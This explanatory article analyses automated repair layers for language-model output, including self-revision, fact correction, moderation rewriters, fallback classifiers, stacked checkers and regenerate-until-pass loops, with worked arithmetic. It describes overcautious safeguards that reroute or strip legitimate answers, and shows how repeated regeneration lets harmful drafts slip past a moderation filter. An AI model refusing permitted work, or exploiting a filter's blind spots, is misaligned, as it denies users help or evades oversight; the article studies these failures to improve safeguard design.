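# When automated repair layers add more errors than they remove

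## What automated repair layers are

An automated repair layer is a stage that changes or replaces a system's initial output, as autocorrect does on a phone. In the recent literature, the output is mostly text or code from a large language model, and the layer may be a second model, a classifier followed by a rewriting step, or the same model prompted to review its own answer. Developers add these layers to remove errors such as false claims, misread characters, bugs, and harmful advice. The layers also add errors, because they sometimes change material that had nothing wrong with it. Whether a layer helps on balance depends on how often it removes and adds errors, and on how good the original output was.

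### Detector, editor, acceptance rule

A repair layer can be divided into three parts, even when one model performs all three functions. The detector determines whether an output, or part of it, is faulty. The editor produces a changed version. The acceptance rule determines which version is released.

Microsoft gives an example in the documentation of its correction service. A model writes "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.1," but in the developer's source text, the latest product is v2.2. The detector marks "SuperWidget v2.1" as ungrounded, meaning that the source does not support it. The editor changes only the version number, to "v2.2", and the service returns the corrected sentence. The program that called the service now needs an acceptance rule. It could accept every correction, or it could run the detector again and accept only corrections that pass.

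Now suppose the source text has a typo and v2.1 was right. The detector and the editor do what they did before, and a second check passes because the new sentence matches the source. The layer has put an error into a correct sentence and has no way to detect it.

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) describes a larger system with the same parts. The detector splits a long answer into single claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It flags any claim with a probability of 0.5 or lower. The editor is a language model that receives the answer, the flagged claims and the evidence. The acceptance rule keeps the new version only if it has higher factual precision, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports. The cycle repeats until precision reaches a target or stops rising.

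Under that rule, a rewrite can replace the original even if it loses supported claims. If seven of an answer's ten claims are supported, its precision is 0.7. A rewrite with four supported claims and one unsupported claim has a precision of 0.8, so it replaces the original despite having three fewer supported claims.

The detector and the repair step can fail independently, which is the main reason to keep them separate. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a layer that checks a model's chemical claims against reference databases. When the detector caught an error and supplied the reference value, the repair worked 80% to 97% of the time. The detector caught 19% to 94% of errors, depending on the kind of claim, so nearly all the variation in how much the layer helped came from the detector.

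*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found a stranger mismatch between recognising errors and correcting them, in older and smaller models working on school mathematics. Of its wrong answers, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% as wrong and corrected 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. Presumably a model that solves a problem afresh sometimes reaches the right answer without identifying its mistake. Li ran the correction step only on answers already known to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would have spoiled.

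### The main types

Repair layers differ in how much of the text they may change. Small-edit correctors, at one end of the range, leave text unchanged by default. Some grammar correctors, for instance, assign an operation to every word, with "keep" as the default. This limits the damage, but a small edit can still make the text worse. Guardrails AI, which makes a software library for checking model outputs, gives an example on its documentation page *validator on fail actions*. When a check for toxic language fails on the text "damn you!", the library's "fix" option returns "you!", which contains no toxic word but is meaningless. The developer can instead choose to send the error message back to the model and ask again, or to return nothing.

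A full rewriter takes in the whole output and writes it out again. It can use context that a word-by-word corrector lacks, but it can also introduce an error at any word. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) deals with old newspapers and books that libraries have scanned and converted to text with optical character recognition (OCR). Language models repair the misread characters well enough, but they also alter text that was already correct, which is called over-correction. Fonseca Cacho therefore combines a full rewriter with a very fine-grained acceptance rule. The model rewrites freely, the rewrite is compared with the original character by character, and a small second model keeps or reverts each difference. In the paper's made-up example, the second model keeps the repair of a scanning error and rejects a modernised spelling and a changed capital.

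In self-revision, the model that wrote the answer also judges and rewrites it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model receives no new evidence between the two passes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes gates from acceptance policies. A gate uses only the first answer to decide whether to request a revision. An acceptance policy waits for the revision and then picks one of the two answers. The acceptance policy has more information, but only the gate can avoid generating a second answer.

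A filter-and-regenerate layer discards a flagged output and draws a new one instead of editing it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a simple version used to protect participants in an experiment. OpenAI's moderation classifier screened each reply before participants saw it. If the classifier flagged a reply, the system suppressed it and sampled others until one passed. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, tested a more limited design at Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire. A rewriter revises a flagged response once, and the same filter screens the rewrite. If the rewrite fails, the system blocks the response.

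Fallback sends a flagged request to another model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that reroute higher-risk queries to lower-performing models. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request. When one flags a request, the system re-runs it on an Anthropic Opus model and labels the answer with that model's name. The block can come before any output or partway through a reply, so fallback only partly fits the definition of a repair layer. It can still make the same kind of mistake, as when a biologist asks a legitimate question that Fable 5 would have answered well and gets a less capable model's answer instead. Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad" and acknowledges false positives.

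### Four outcomes

To find out what a repair layer does, one has to compare the same items before and after it. An item may be a whole answer, a single claim, a line of code or a character. If each item is either correct or wrong, there are four possibilities: correct and kept, correct and broken, wrong and fixed, wrong and left wrong. Zhang counts them for an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that answered 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages and then revised its answers:

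| | Correct after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 2,762 kept | 159 broken |
| **Wrong before** | 122 fixed | 227 left wrong |

The recovery rate is the share of wrong items that the layer corrects, here 122 out of 349, or 35%. The harm rate is the share of correct items that it makes wrong, here 159 out of 2,921, or 5.4%. The net effect is errors removed minus errors added, here 122 minus 159, or a loss of 37 correct answers.

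In this case, the model's accuracy falls even though the recovery rate is more than six times the harm rate, because the model started with about eight times as many correct answers as wrong ones. The higher the initial accuracy, the lower the harm rate must be for a given recovery rate to produce a net gain.

In the table, "left wrong" includes wrong answers that the model changed into different wrong answers. The counts also depend on what one treats as an item. A rewrite that fixes one claim in a paragraph and breaks another has a net effect of zero if one counts claims, but it appears to have changed nothing if one counts whole paragraphs.

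### Where the damage gets in

Repair layers most obviously add errors through false alarms, when the detector flags something correct and the editor changes it. Polat and colleagues' detector flagged 116 band gaps, a property of materials that governs how they conduct electricity, as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The reference database held values from a calculation method that gives results 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. An editor that accepts every flag will replace the correct number with the database's number. A false alarm does no harm to the output if the editor rechecks the text and leaves it unchanged, so the harm rate depends on both the detector and the editor.

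A repair layer can also detect an error correctly but replace it with the wrong text. Fonseca Cacho isolated this problem by giving a language model the exact location of every error in a set of OCR texts, as a perfect detector would, and asking it to replace each marked stretch. The character error rate was 0.0562, compared with 0.0275 without correction, so the repair roughly doubled the errors. Counting marked stretches instead of characters would hide this increase, because a wrong stretch still counts as one error after a wrong replacement.

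A repair layer can also have side effects, where it fixes the fault it targeted but something else goes wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) studied clinical AI systems that work through a case in stages. A structured correction resolved 67% to 79% of first errors, depending on the set of cases, but new potential harm followed in 28% to 33%. Some of that harm may have had other causes, since a new problem also appeared in 16% of cases with no intervention. A bare rejection, which told the system only that it was wrong, was followed by less new harm than the structured correction in all three sets of cases, but it also fixed far fewer of the original errors.

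Loss of useful content is the hardest to see, because every remaining sentence may be true and harmless. Hu and colleagues selected one pipeline, and human reviewers labelled all 117 of its rewrites safe and relevant. In a closer reading of 109 examples, the rewrites that still answered the question averaged 248 words, down from 382, and those that turned into polite refusals averaged 61, down from 326. Some replies on topics close to self-harm had lost their information about crisis services. A measure of harm or relevance does not penalize that omission, though the missing information could matter more to the reader than anything else in the reply.

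FactCorrector similarly loses correct claims. In a human check of 30 answers, it corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims but lost 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers had on average 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so it fixed roughly 1.5 errors and lost roughly 1.2 correct claims per answer. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missing fact is compared with a false one, which the net effect as defined above does not account for.

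### How the question arose

Much of the current interest goes back to a 2023 disagreement about self-revision. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, write feedback on it, and revise it using the feedback, for up to four rounds. The paper tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's preference score on dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but the gains on mathematics were only 0 to 0.2 points. The paper attributed this to the models' inability to tell whether there was an error. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good.

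A few months later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. The GPT-4 test used 200 questions, so the net loss over two rounds was 13 correct answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on a full set of 1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

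Huang and colleagues also offered an explanation for the reasoning gains found in some earlier work. Those experiments used the true answer to stop revision as soon as the model was right, so a correct answer could never become a wrong one and the harm rate was fixed at zero. With the same stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%.

Huang and colleagues criticized *Self-Refine* for a different reason. One of its seven tasks asks for text that contains a long list of given concepts, and they argued that the first prompt stated this requirement less clearly than the feedback prompt did. When they put the full instruction into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision, and revising lowered the score to 75.1.

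The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Both found that revision without outside help did not help with mathematics, and both concluded that this was because the model could not judge its own answers. The large gains in *Self-Refine* came mostly on tasks such as dialogue, where judges chose the version they preferred and there was no correct answer that revision could make wrong. The models in both papers are long out of date, and Zhang's 2026 measurements on 29 newer open models include both large gains and clear losses.

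## The arithmetic of one repair pass and of repeated passes

Let p be the initial accuracy, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate. One repair pass fixes a share r of the wrong items, which make up 1−p of the total, and breaks a share h of the correct items, which make up p. The change in accuracy is therefore:

(1−p)r − ph

This arithmetic is exact for any repair layer if the scores before and after the repair cover the same items. It becomes a prediction only when rates measured on some items are applied to others.

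Setting the change to zero and solving for p gives the break-even initial accuracy, r/(r+h). The layer raises accuracy if p is below this value and lowers it if p is above. For example, if a layer fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, its break-even accuracy is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) writes the same condition for a net gain as r > h × p/(1−p). The multiplier p/(1−p) is the number of correct items for each wrong one, which is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a layer with a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

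The GPT-4 test by Huang and colleagues was in this range. Only nine of the 200 answers were wrong at the start, and the first round of revision caused a net loss of eight correct answers. Reitich calculates that this round must have broken between eight and 17 correct answers, a harm rate of 4.2% to 8.9%. The recovery rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%, because the published totals don't show which answers changed.

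Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same break-even rule and report results on newer models. A harm rate of about 0.5% separated the models that revision helped or did not hurt from those it made worse. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 percentage points, and GPT-5 lost accuracy. The 0.5% threshold is roughly what the formula gives for a strong model. At 95% accuracy and a recovery rate of 10%, the break-even harm rate is 0.53%.

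### Two cases with the same recovery rate

Zhang's study of 29 open models includes two cases in which revision fixed 35% of the wrong answers. One is Llama-3.1-70B on the yes/no questions of the BoolQ test, from the earlier table. The other is a smaller model of the same family on the GSM8K school maths problems.

| | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,270 | 1,319 |
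| Initial accuracy | 89.3% | 17.4% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 122 | 381 |
| Correct answers broken | 159 | 44 |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| Break-even initial accuracy | 86.5% | 64.6% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +25.5 points |

The smaller model was more than three times as likely to spoil a correct answer, but it still gained 25 points because it had few correct answers to spoil. If it had started at 89.3% accuracy with the same two rates, it would have lost about 13 points. Its actual starting accuracy was low for this model on these problems, so part of the gain probably came from a first pass that was weaker than it needed to be.

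Low initial accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain, since the recovery and harm rates may also be worse on hard items. Reitich had one model write two answers to each GSM8K problem and a second model choose between them, which is a kind of repair if we treat the first answer as the original. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0% over all 1,319 problems, but fell from 53.7% to 51.5% on the 134 with the longest statements, the group with the lowest initial accuracy. In that group, the recovery rate was only about 4% and the harm rate was 7.5%, so the break-even accuracy was roughly 35%. The group is small, and Reitich chose to sort by number of sentences after trying six features, so the result is more an illustration than a finding about long problems.

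### Splitting the rates between detector and editor

The rates r and h are each the product of a detector term and an editor term. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of wrong items it flags, and let g be the chance that the editor corrects a flagged wrong item. Then r = sg. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items the detector flags, and let b be the chance that the editor breaks a flagged correct item. Then h = fb. If there is an acceptance rule, r is also multiplied by the chance that the rule accepts a correction, and h by the chance that it accepts a change that breaks a correct item.

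Suppose a detector flags 90% of wrong items and 10% of correct ones, and the editor fixes 80% of the wrong items it receives and breaks 30% of the correct ones. The layer then fixes 72% of all wrong items (r) and breaks 3% of all correct ones (h), so it breaks even at an accuracy of 96%. If 95% of 1,000 items are correct, the detector flags 45 wrong items and 95 correct ones, so two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. The layer still fixes slightly more items than it breaks, with 36 fixes and 28 or 29 breaks. At an accuracy of 97%, it makes about 22 fixes and 29 breaks.

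Some detectors give a probability q that an item is wrong. Editing that item helps on average if qg > (1−q)b, or equivalently if q > b/(g+b). For the editor in the example, the threshold is 27%. FactCorrector, the claim-checking system, uses 50%. Without its acceptance rule, 50% would be the best threshold only if the editor were as likely to spoil a correct claim as to fix a wrong one.

On yes/no questions, changing a wrong answer makes it right and changing a right answer makes it wrong. The editor terms g and b are therefore both 1, apart from the occasional unreadable answer, and drop out. The 35% and 5.4% for Llama-3.1-70B are the shares of wrong and right answers, respectively, that the model changed.

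When questions have four options, the result also depends on how well the editor corrects the errors it is shown. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models were told whether each of their answers was wrong, but not what the right answer was, which is equivalent to having a perfect detector. All five models were more accurate than with ordinary self-reflection, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. The models varied a good deal in how often they corrected answers they had been told were wrong. A model that rules out its first answer and guesses at random among the other three will correct 33.3% of its errors on average, so a recovery rate of about a third on such a test is no evidence of skill at correcting.

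### When a break costs more than a fix is worth

The formula so far gives a fix and a break equal and opposite weight. A developer may want to weight breaks more heavily, for instance because users check a text less carefully once they know software has corrected it. If a break does w times as much harm as a fix does good, the weighted change is (1−p)r − wph, and the break-even becomes r/(r+wh). Zhang includes such a weight and also subtracts a term for the computation the revision uses, but the reported experiments set the weight to one and the computation term to zero.

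The layer is worth having as long as the weight w is smaller than the number of fixes divided by the number of breaks. In another of Zhang's BoolQ cases, the open model Olmo-3.1-32B fixed 96 answers and broke 40, so revision is worthwhile at any weight below 2.4. At a weight of 3, the break-even accuracy drops from 93.6% to 82.9%. The model's initial accuracy of 85.8% is above that, so revision does more harm than good. For Llama-3.1-8B on the maths problems, revision is worthwhile until the weight reaches 8.7.

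The weight also helps judge trades between different kinds of error. Per answer, FactCorrector loses about 1.2 correct claims and fixes about 1.5 wrong ones. That trade is good if losing a correct claim does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good. Many people would probably accept it for a casual summary but might not for a list of a drug's side effects.

### Long outputs

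The break-even condition becomes very strict when the items are words, because nearly all the words in most texts are correct. If 1% of the words in a 1,000-word text are wrong, a layer that fixes 60% of the errors fixes six words. Breaking six of the 990 correct words, about 0.6%, cancels that gain. If only 0.1% of the words are wrong, the same layer cancels its gain by breaking about one correct word in 1,700.

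It is hard for a full rewriter to break even. If it alters 5% of the correct words in the text that is 1% wrong, 88% of those alterations have to be harmless for it to do so.

A layer can also reduce the share of wrong words and still annoy many of its users. Suppose people send messages of 100 words, again with 1% of words wrong, and the layer fixes 60% of the errors and breaks 0.3% of the correct words. The share of wrong words falls from 1% to 0.7%. But if the breaks fall at random, 26% of the messages that had no errors will gain at least one, so people who type carefully would be right to turn the layer off.

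### Repeated passes

Some systems run the repair step again on its own output. Suppose the two rates stay the same on every pass. Each item is then either correct or wrong, a wrong item becomes correct with probability r, and a correct one becomes wrong with probability h. This is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. One pass changes the accuracy from p to:

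p(1−h) + (1−p)r

Subtracting r/(r+h) from both the old and the new accuracy shows that each pass multiplies the distance between the accuracy and r/(r+h) by 1−r−h. If that factor is between 0 and 1, as it usually is, each pass moves the accuracy closer to r/(r+h), by a smaller amount each time.

The end point of repeated passes equals the one-pass break-even accuracy. At that accuracy, a pass fixes as many items as it breaks, so further passes cause no net change.

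Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from one round of revision and predicted the accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. They call the end point an upper bound, which is accurate for a model that starts below it, but a model that starts above it gets worse with every pass.

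Zhang's two cases move in opposite directions. In the one measured pass, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 89.3% to 88.2%. If the rates stayed constant, the 8B model would reach 54.7% after two passes and 63.7% after five, and the 70B model would fall to 87.5% and then 86.7%.

Initial accuracy does not affect the final accuracy. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B sets of starting answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and repeated revision brought all of them to the same final accuracy. So a developer who repeatedly runs a mediocre repair loop on an excellent model's answers will end up with the accuracy the loop converges to.

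Answers can keep changing even when accuracy is steady. Once its accuracy levelled off, Llama-3.1-8B would still fix about 163 of the 1,319 answers on every pass and break another 163. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) reports a version of this in code, where some repair loops alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one.

If the harm rate is zero, repeated passes move accuracy toward 100%, and even a modest recovery rate gets it close. Llama-3.1-8B would reach about 90% after five passes. Repeated revision therefore looks very good when it stops as soon as an answer is right, because no right answer can then be made wrong. Huang and colleagues objected to this practice in earlier experiments.

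### An older version of the problem

Early models of software debugging assumed that the number of errors removed plus the number remaining stayed constant. Shooman and Natarajan (1977), in *Effect of Manpower Deployment and Bug Generation on Software Error Models*, dropped that assumption, partly because program managers had told them that debugging always creates some bugs. A programmer might mistype the correction, misunderstand the fault, fix it in only one place, or fix it properly but cause a different fault. In their models, new errors appear in proportion to the number of errors detected, corrected or remaining.

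When new errors are proportional to corrections, and every five corrections create one new bug on average, clearing 100 bugs takes 125 corrections. If each correction creates one or more new bugs on average, the work never ends. If the average is below one, debugging eventually clears the program, because only corrections introduce new bugs, and corrections become rare as the bugs run out. A repair layer that re-examines every item on every pass is at a disadvantage because its false alarms come from correct items, and there are more of those as the output improves.

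### Why the rates do not stay constant

The recovery rate falls with each pass because the easiest errors are repaired first. Suppose half of a model's errors each have a 70% chance of repair on every pass, and the model cannot repair the other half. The recovery rate is 35% on the first pass, 16% on the second and 6% on the third, as unrepairable errors make up more of what remains. If repair introduced no new errors, the constant-rate formula would give an eventual accuracy of 100%, but half of the original errors would never be repaired.

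Real loops seem to run out of easy errors quickly. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* reports that, in runs of up to five passes, the additional information gained fell to almost nothing after the first revision. Li's "error depth hypothesis" suggests something similar about differences between models, that stronger models make fewer mistakes but deeper ones that are harder to correct. If so, switching to a better model makes the repair layer less useful both by raising p and by lowering r.

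The harm rate can also drift. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a loop in which a model checks its own answer and revises it if it fails. Over successive rounds, models became worse at recognising the correct answers still in the loop, although the loop as a whole fixed more answers than it broke. Selection may explain much of this, because answers the model recognises as correct leave the loop, and the correct ones that remain are those it has already misjudged.

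An item's history can also affect its chance of being repaired, which a two-state chain doesn't allow for. When making small edits, the models that Wang-Lin and colleagues tested repaired broken programs more than twice as often if the programs had been correct at the start of the loop. Presumably a program that a model has just damaged is closer to a working one than a program that never worked.

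Yang and colleagues, however, found the recovery and harm rates nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B. Their procedure suits the assumption of constant rates, since in each round the model was asked the question again and saw only its latest answer. Their test with different starting accuracies is weaker support than it looks, because even if every question had its own recovery and harm rates, each question's accuracy would still settle at its own level wherever it started, and so would the average.

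Differences between items cause the largest prediction errors when the mix of items changes. Reitich measured the rates on arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nesting and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When the new problems all came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

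Reitich also chained two different repair steps and predicted the final accuracy by combining their rates. With a single set of rates for all problems, the prediction was 12 points too high on pairs of linear equations and 11 points too high on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced the error to under 2 points on the equations, but only to 6 on the nested arithmetic.

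## Stacking checks and regenerating until one passes

A developer who does not trust one check can run k checks in series and release an output only if all of them accept it. Checks don't edit outputs, so they can't add errors to a correct one as repeated editing passes can, but they can reject it. After a rejection, the system either releases nothing or generates a new output and checks that.

### Independent checks

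Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a check accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 500 correct ones and 150 wrong ones, so 76.9% of the accepted answers are correct. If a second check also accepts 30% of the wrong answers that reach it, 45 remain and the share of correct answers rises to 91.7%. After five such checks, only about one wrong answer remains and the share is 99.8%.

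The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Let t be the true-accept rate, the share of correct answers that a check accepts, and let a be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Each check multiplies the odds by t/a, so after k checks the odds are:

p/(1−p) × (t/a)^k

Each check adds the same amount, log(t/a), to the log-odds that a released answer is correct. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves this for checks that err independently, meaning that once we know whether an answer is correct, one check's verdict doesn't help predict another's. In the example, cutting the share of wrong answers tenfold takes about two more checks.

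Because the odds depend only on the ratio t/a, a check that rejects many correct answers can improve the odds more than a lenient one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such checks, includes an example of each. A language model judging answers to MATH-500 problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, which multiplies the odds by 2.5. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which multiplies the odds by 30. However, the wrong answers in the AceMath test were artificial corruptions and may have been easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

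### Errors that survive the early checks

Checks rarely err independently, especially when they come from the same model or from models with similar training. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models the case where some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Each wrong answer has its own probability a of passing a check, and a is the same for all k checks in the series. The formula for the odds then contains the average of a^k over all wrong answers, whereas the independent formula contains the average false-accept rate raised to the power k.

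In an extreme case, 30% of wrong answers pass every check and the other 70% pass none. The first check still has a false-accept rate of 30%, but later checks catch none of the remaining wrong answers.

Han's worked example is milder. Half of the answers are correct, and checks accept every correct answer and on average 30% of wrong ones. Any two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, so both checks accept 15.3% of wrong answers, compared with 9% if they were independent. The second column below follows from the distribution Han assumes.

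| Checks | Wrong answers reaching the last check that it accepts | Released answers correct, if checks were independent | Released answers correct, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The errors that survive the early checks are the ones most likely to fool the checker, so each later check removes a smaller share of them. A developer who tested one check and extrapolated to five would expect 99.8% of released answers to be correct but would get 95.3%, which means about 20 times as many wrong answers. Once there are many of these correlated checks, doubling their number cuts the share of wrong answers only to about a third, whereas each independent check cuts it by 70%.

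If the checks have a blind spot, a kind of error they always accept, there is also a ceiling. Let c be the share of wrong answers that fall in the blind spot. However many checks the developer adds, the share of released answers that are correct stays below:

p/(p + (1−p)c)

If half of the answers are correct and every check misses the same 10% of the wrong ones, at most 90.9% of the answers that pass will be correct. The only ways to raise that limit are to improve the original answers or to add a check that catches the errors the others miss.

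### When checks also reject correct answers

Real checks reject some correct answers, such as valid code written in an unusual style. Han extends the model by giving each correct answer its own chance of passing as well. In the example below, a check accepts on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a single check helps.

| Checks | Correct answers that survive | Released answers correct, if checks were independent | Released answers correct, in Han's model |
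|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 18% | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | nearly 100% | 62.3% |

The accuracy of the released answers peaks at five checks because a sixth would accept 77.7% of the remaining wrong answers and only 76.5% of the remaining correct ones. Five is the best number only for a developer who cares solely about that accuracy. Going from one check to five raises it by about ten percentage points but discards nearly three-quarters of the correct answers that one check would have released.

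Han shows that the effect of a long series of checks depends on the answers that pass almost every time. If nearly undetectable errors are rarer than correct answers that almost always pass, more checks keep helping. If the two are equally rare, accuracy levels off below 100%. If the errors are more common, accuracy eventually falls toward zero, even though each check alone accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

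These results are mathematical, and Han tested them only on synthetic data. In one simulation, Han fitted the model to eight verdicts on each wrong answer. The model predicted that 95.4% of answers would be correct after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the estimation method works when the assumptions hold, but not that real checkers satisfy them. Two verdicts per wrong answer were enough to estimate the correlation roughly. The ceiling was much harder to estimate, because with five verdicts per answer, errors that always pass look almost the same as errors that pass 97% of the time.

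### Regenerating until a draft passes

For filter-and-regenerate layers, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give exact formulas that apply when drafts are independent and every draft has the same chance of being correct. A single draft passes all k checks with probability:

s = p·t^k + (1−p)·a^k

The system needs 1/s drafts on average, and the share of released answers that are wrong is (1−p)·a^k/s, the same as it would be without regeneration. In this simple case, regeneration replaces rejected drafts but doesn't make the released answers more accurate.

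When a system regenerates drafts until one passes, rejecting correct drafts lowers accuracy, because each rejection gives a wrong draft another chance to pass. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, if half of the drafts are correct and a single check accepts 30% of wrong ones, 76.9% of the final answers are correct when the check accepts every correct draft, but 62.5% are when it accepts only half of them. This contradicts Han's suggestion that false rejections add time but don't reduce accuracy.

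Regeneration is most dangerous when every draft is bad, perhaps because the model has a false belief about the subject or because any direct answer to the request would be harmful. Suppose a filter misses 5% of bad drafts. The chance of releasing one within n tries is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for ten tries and 64% for twenty. If the loop runs until something passes, it will certainly release a bad draft, after 20 tries on average. A limit of one retry, like the one in Hu and colleagues' moderation pipeline, would keep the chance just under 10%.

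The 40% figure applies if each new draft has an independent 5% chance of slipping through. If the filter instead missed every bad draft on 5% of requests and caught every one on the rest, ten tries would release a bad draft on 5% of requests, the same as one try. With the same average miss rate, the true figure therefore lies between 5% and 40%, and gets closer to 40% as the drafts differ more from one another. A second filter that also misses 5% cuts the 40% to 2.5% if the two filters err independently, but only to about 16% if their verdicts on bad drafts have a correlation of 0.3.

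A developer has to decide how many tries to allow without knowing which few requests are hopeless. Suppose 500 of 10,000 requests produce only bad drafts and the other 9,500 produce only good ones. Suppose also that the filter accepts 95% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones.

| Try | Good drafts released | Bad drafts released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,025 | 25 |
| 2 | 451 | 24 |
| 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 21 |
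| 5 to 10 | 0 | 108 |

The second try is well worth making. The third releases as many bad drafts as good ones, and nearly everything released after that is bad. The filter is as accurate on the tenth try as on the first, but by then the only requests left are those the model can't answer well. After two rejections in a row, there is a 95% chance that the request is one of these, so it is better to release nothing or pass the request to a person.

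### Experiments on resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in code. Models wrote up to 1,000 solutions to each of a set of short programming problems. The researchers accepted solutions that passed the problems' standard tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which of these were wrong. The more attempts it took to get a pass, the more likely the passing solution was to be wrong, because models solved the easy problems within a few attempts and only hard ones remained. If releasing a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even ignoring the computation used. If the harm was greater, the best number of attempts could be zero. The effect was much weaker for some model families than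 for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

They also found that many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they were given, because too many of the solutions that passed were wrong.

Later work found similar problems in mathematics. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), manual checks gave lower accuracy than automatic grading. The gap was larger on harder problems and persisted however many solutions the model sampled. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed, and had human experts recheck the passing answers. The share of passing answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, and language-model judges underestimated that share.

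*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) adds that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this on school mathematics with GPT-4o mini as the checker. The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model in the same family.

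This can be true even though Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have more wrong answers among those that pass. Suppose the small model is wrong 60% of the time and the large one 7% of the time. If the check has the false-accept rates that Rajput and colleagues measured and never rejects a correct answer, about 15% of the small model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with about 4% of the large model's. The large model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. A developer who switches to a better model still has to measure the check's false-accept rate again, because the rate measured on the old model no longer applies.

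Stroebl and colleagues considered false rejections a smaller problem, since a system can keep generating until a correct answer passes. They noted that this would fail if a check rejected every correct solution to a problem, but were unsure whether that happens in practice. It does happen when models write the checks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested model-written programs that check the work of AI agents, and 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything submitted for their task. A loop that uses such a program runs until it reaches its limit and releases nothing.

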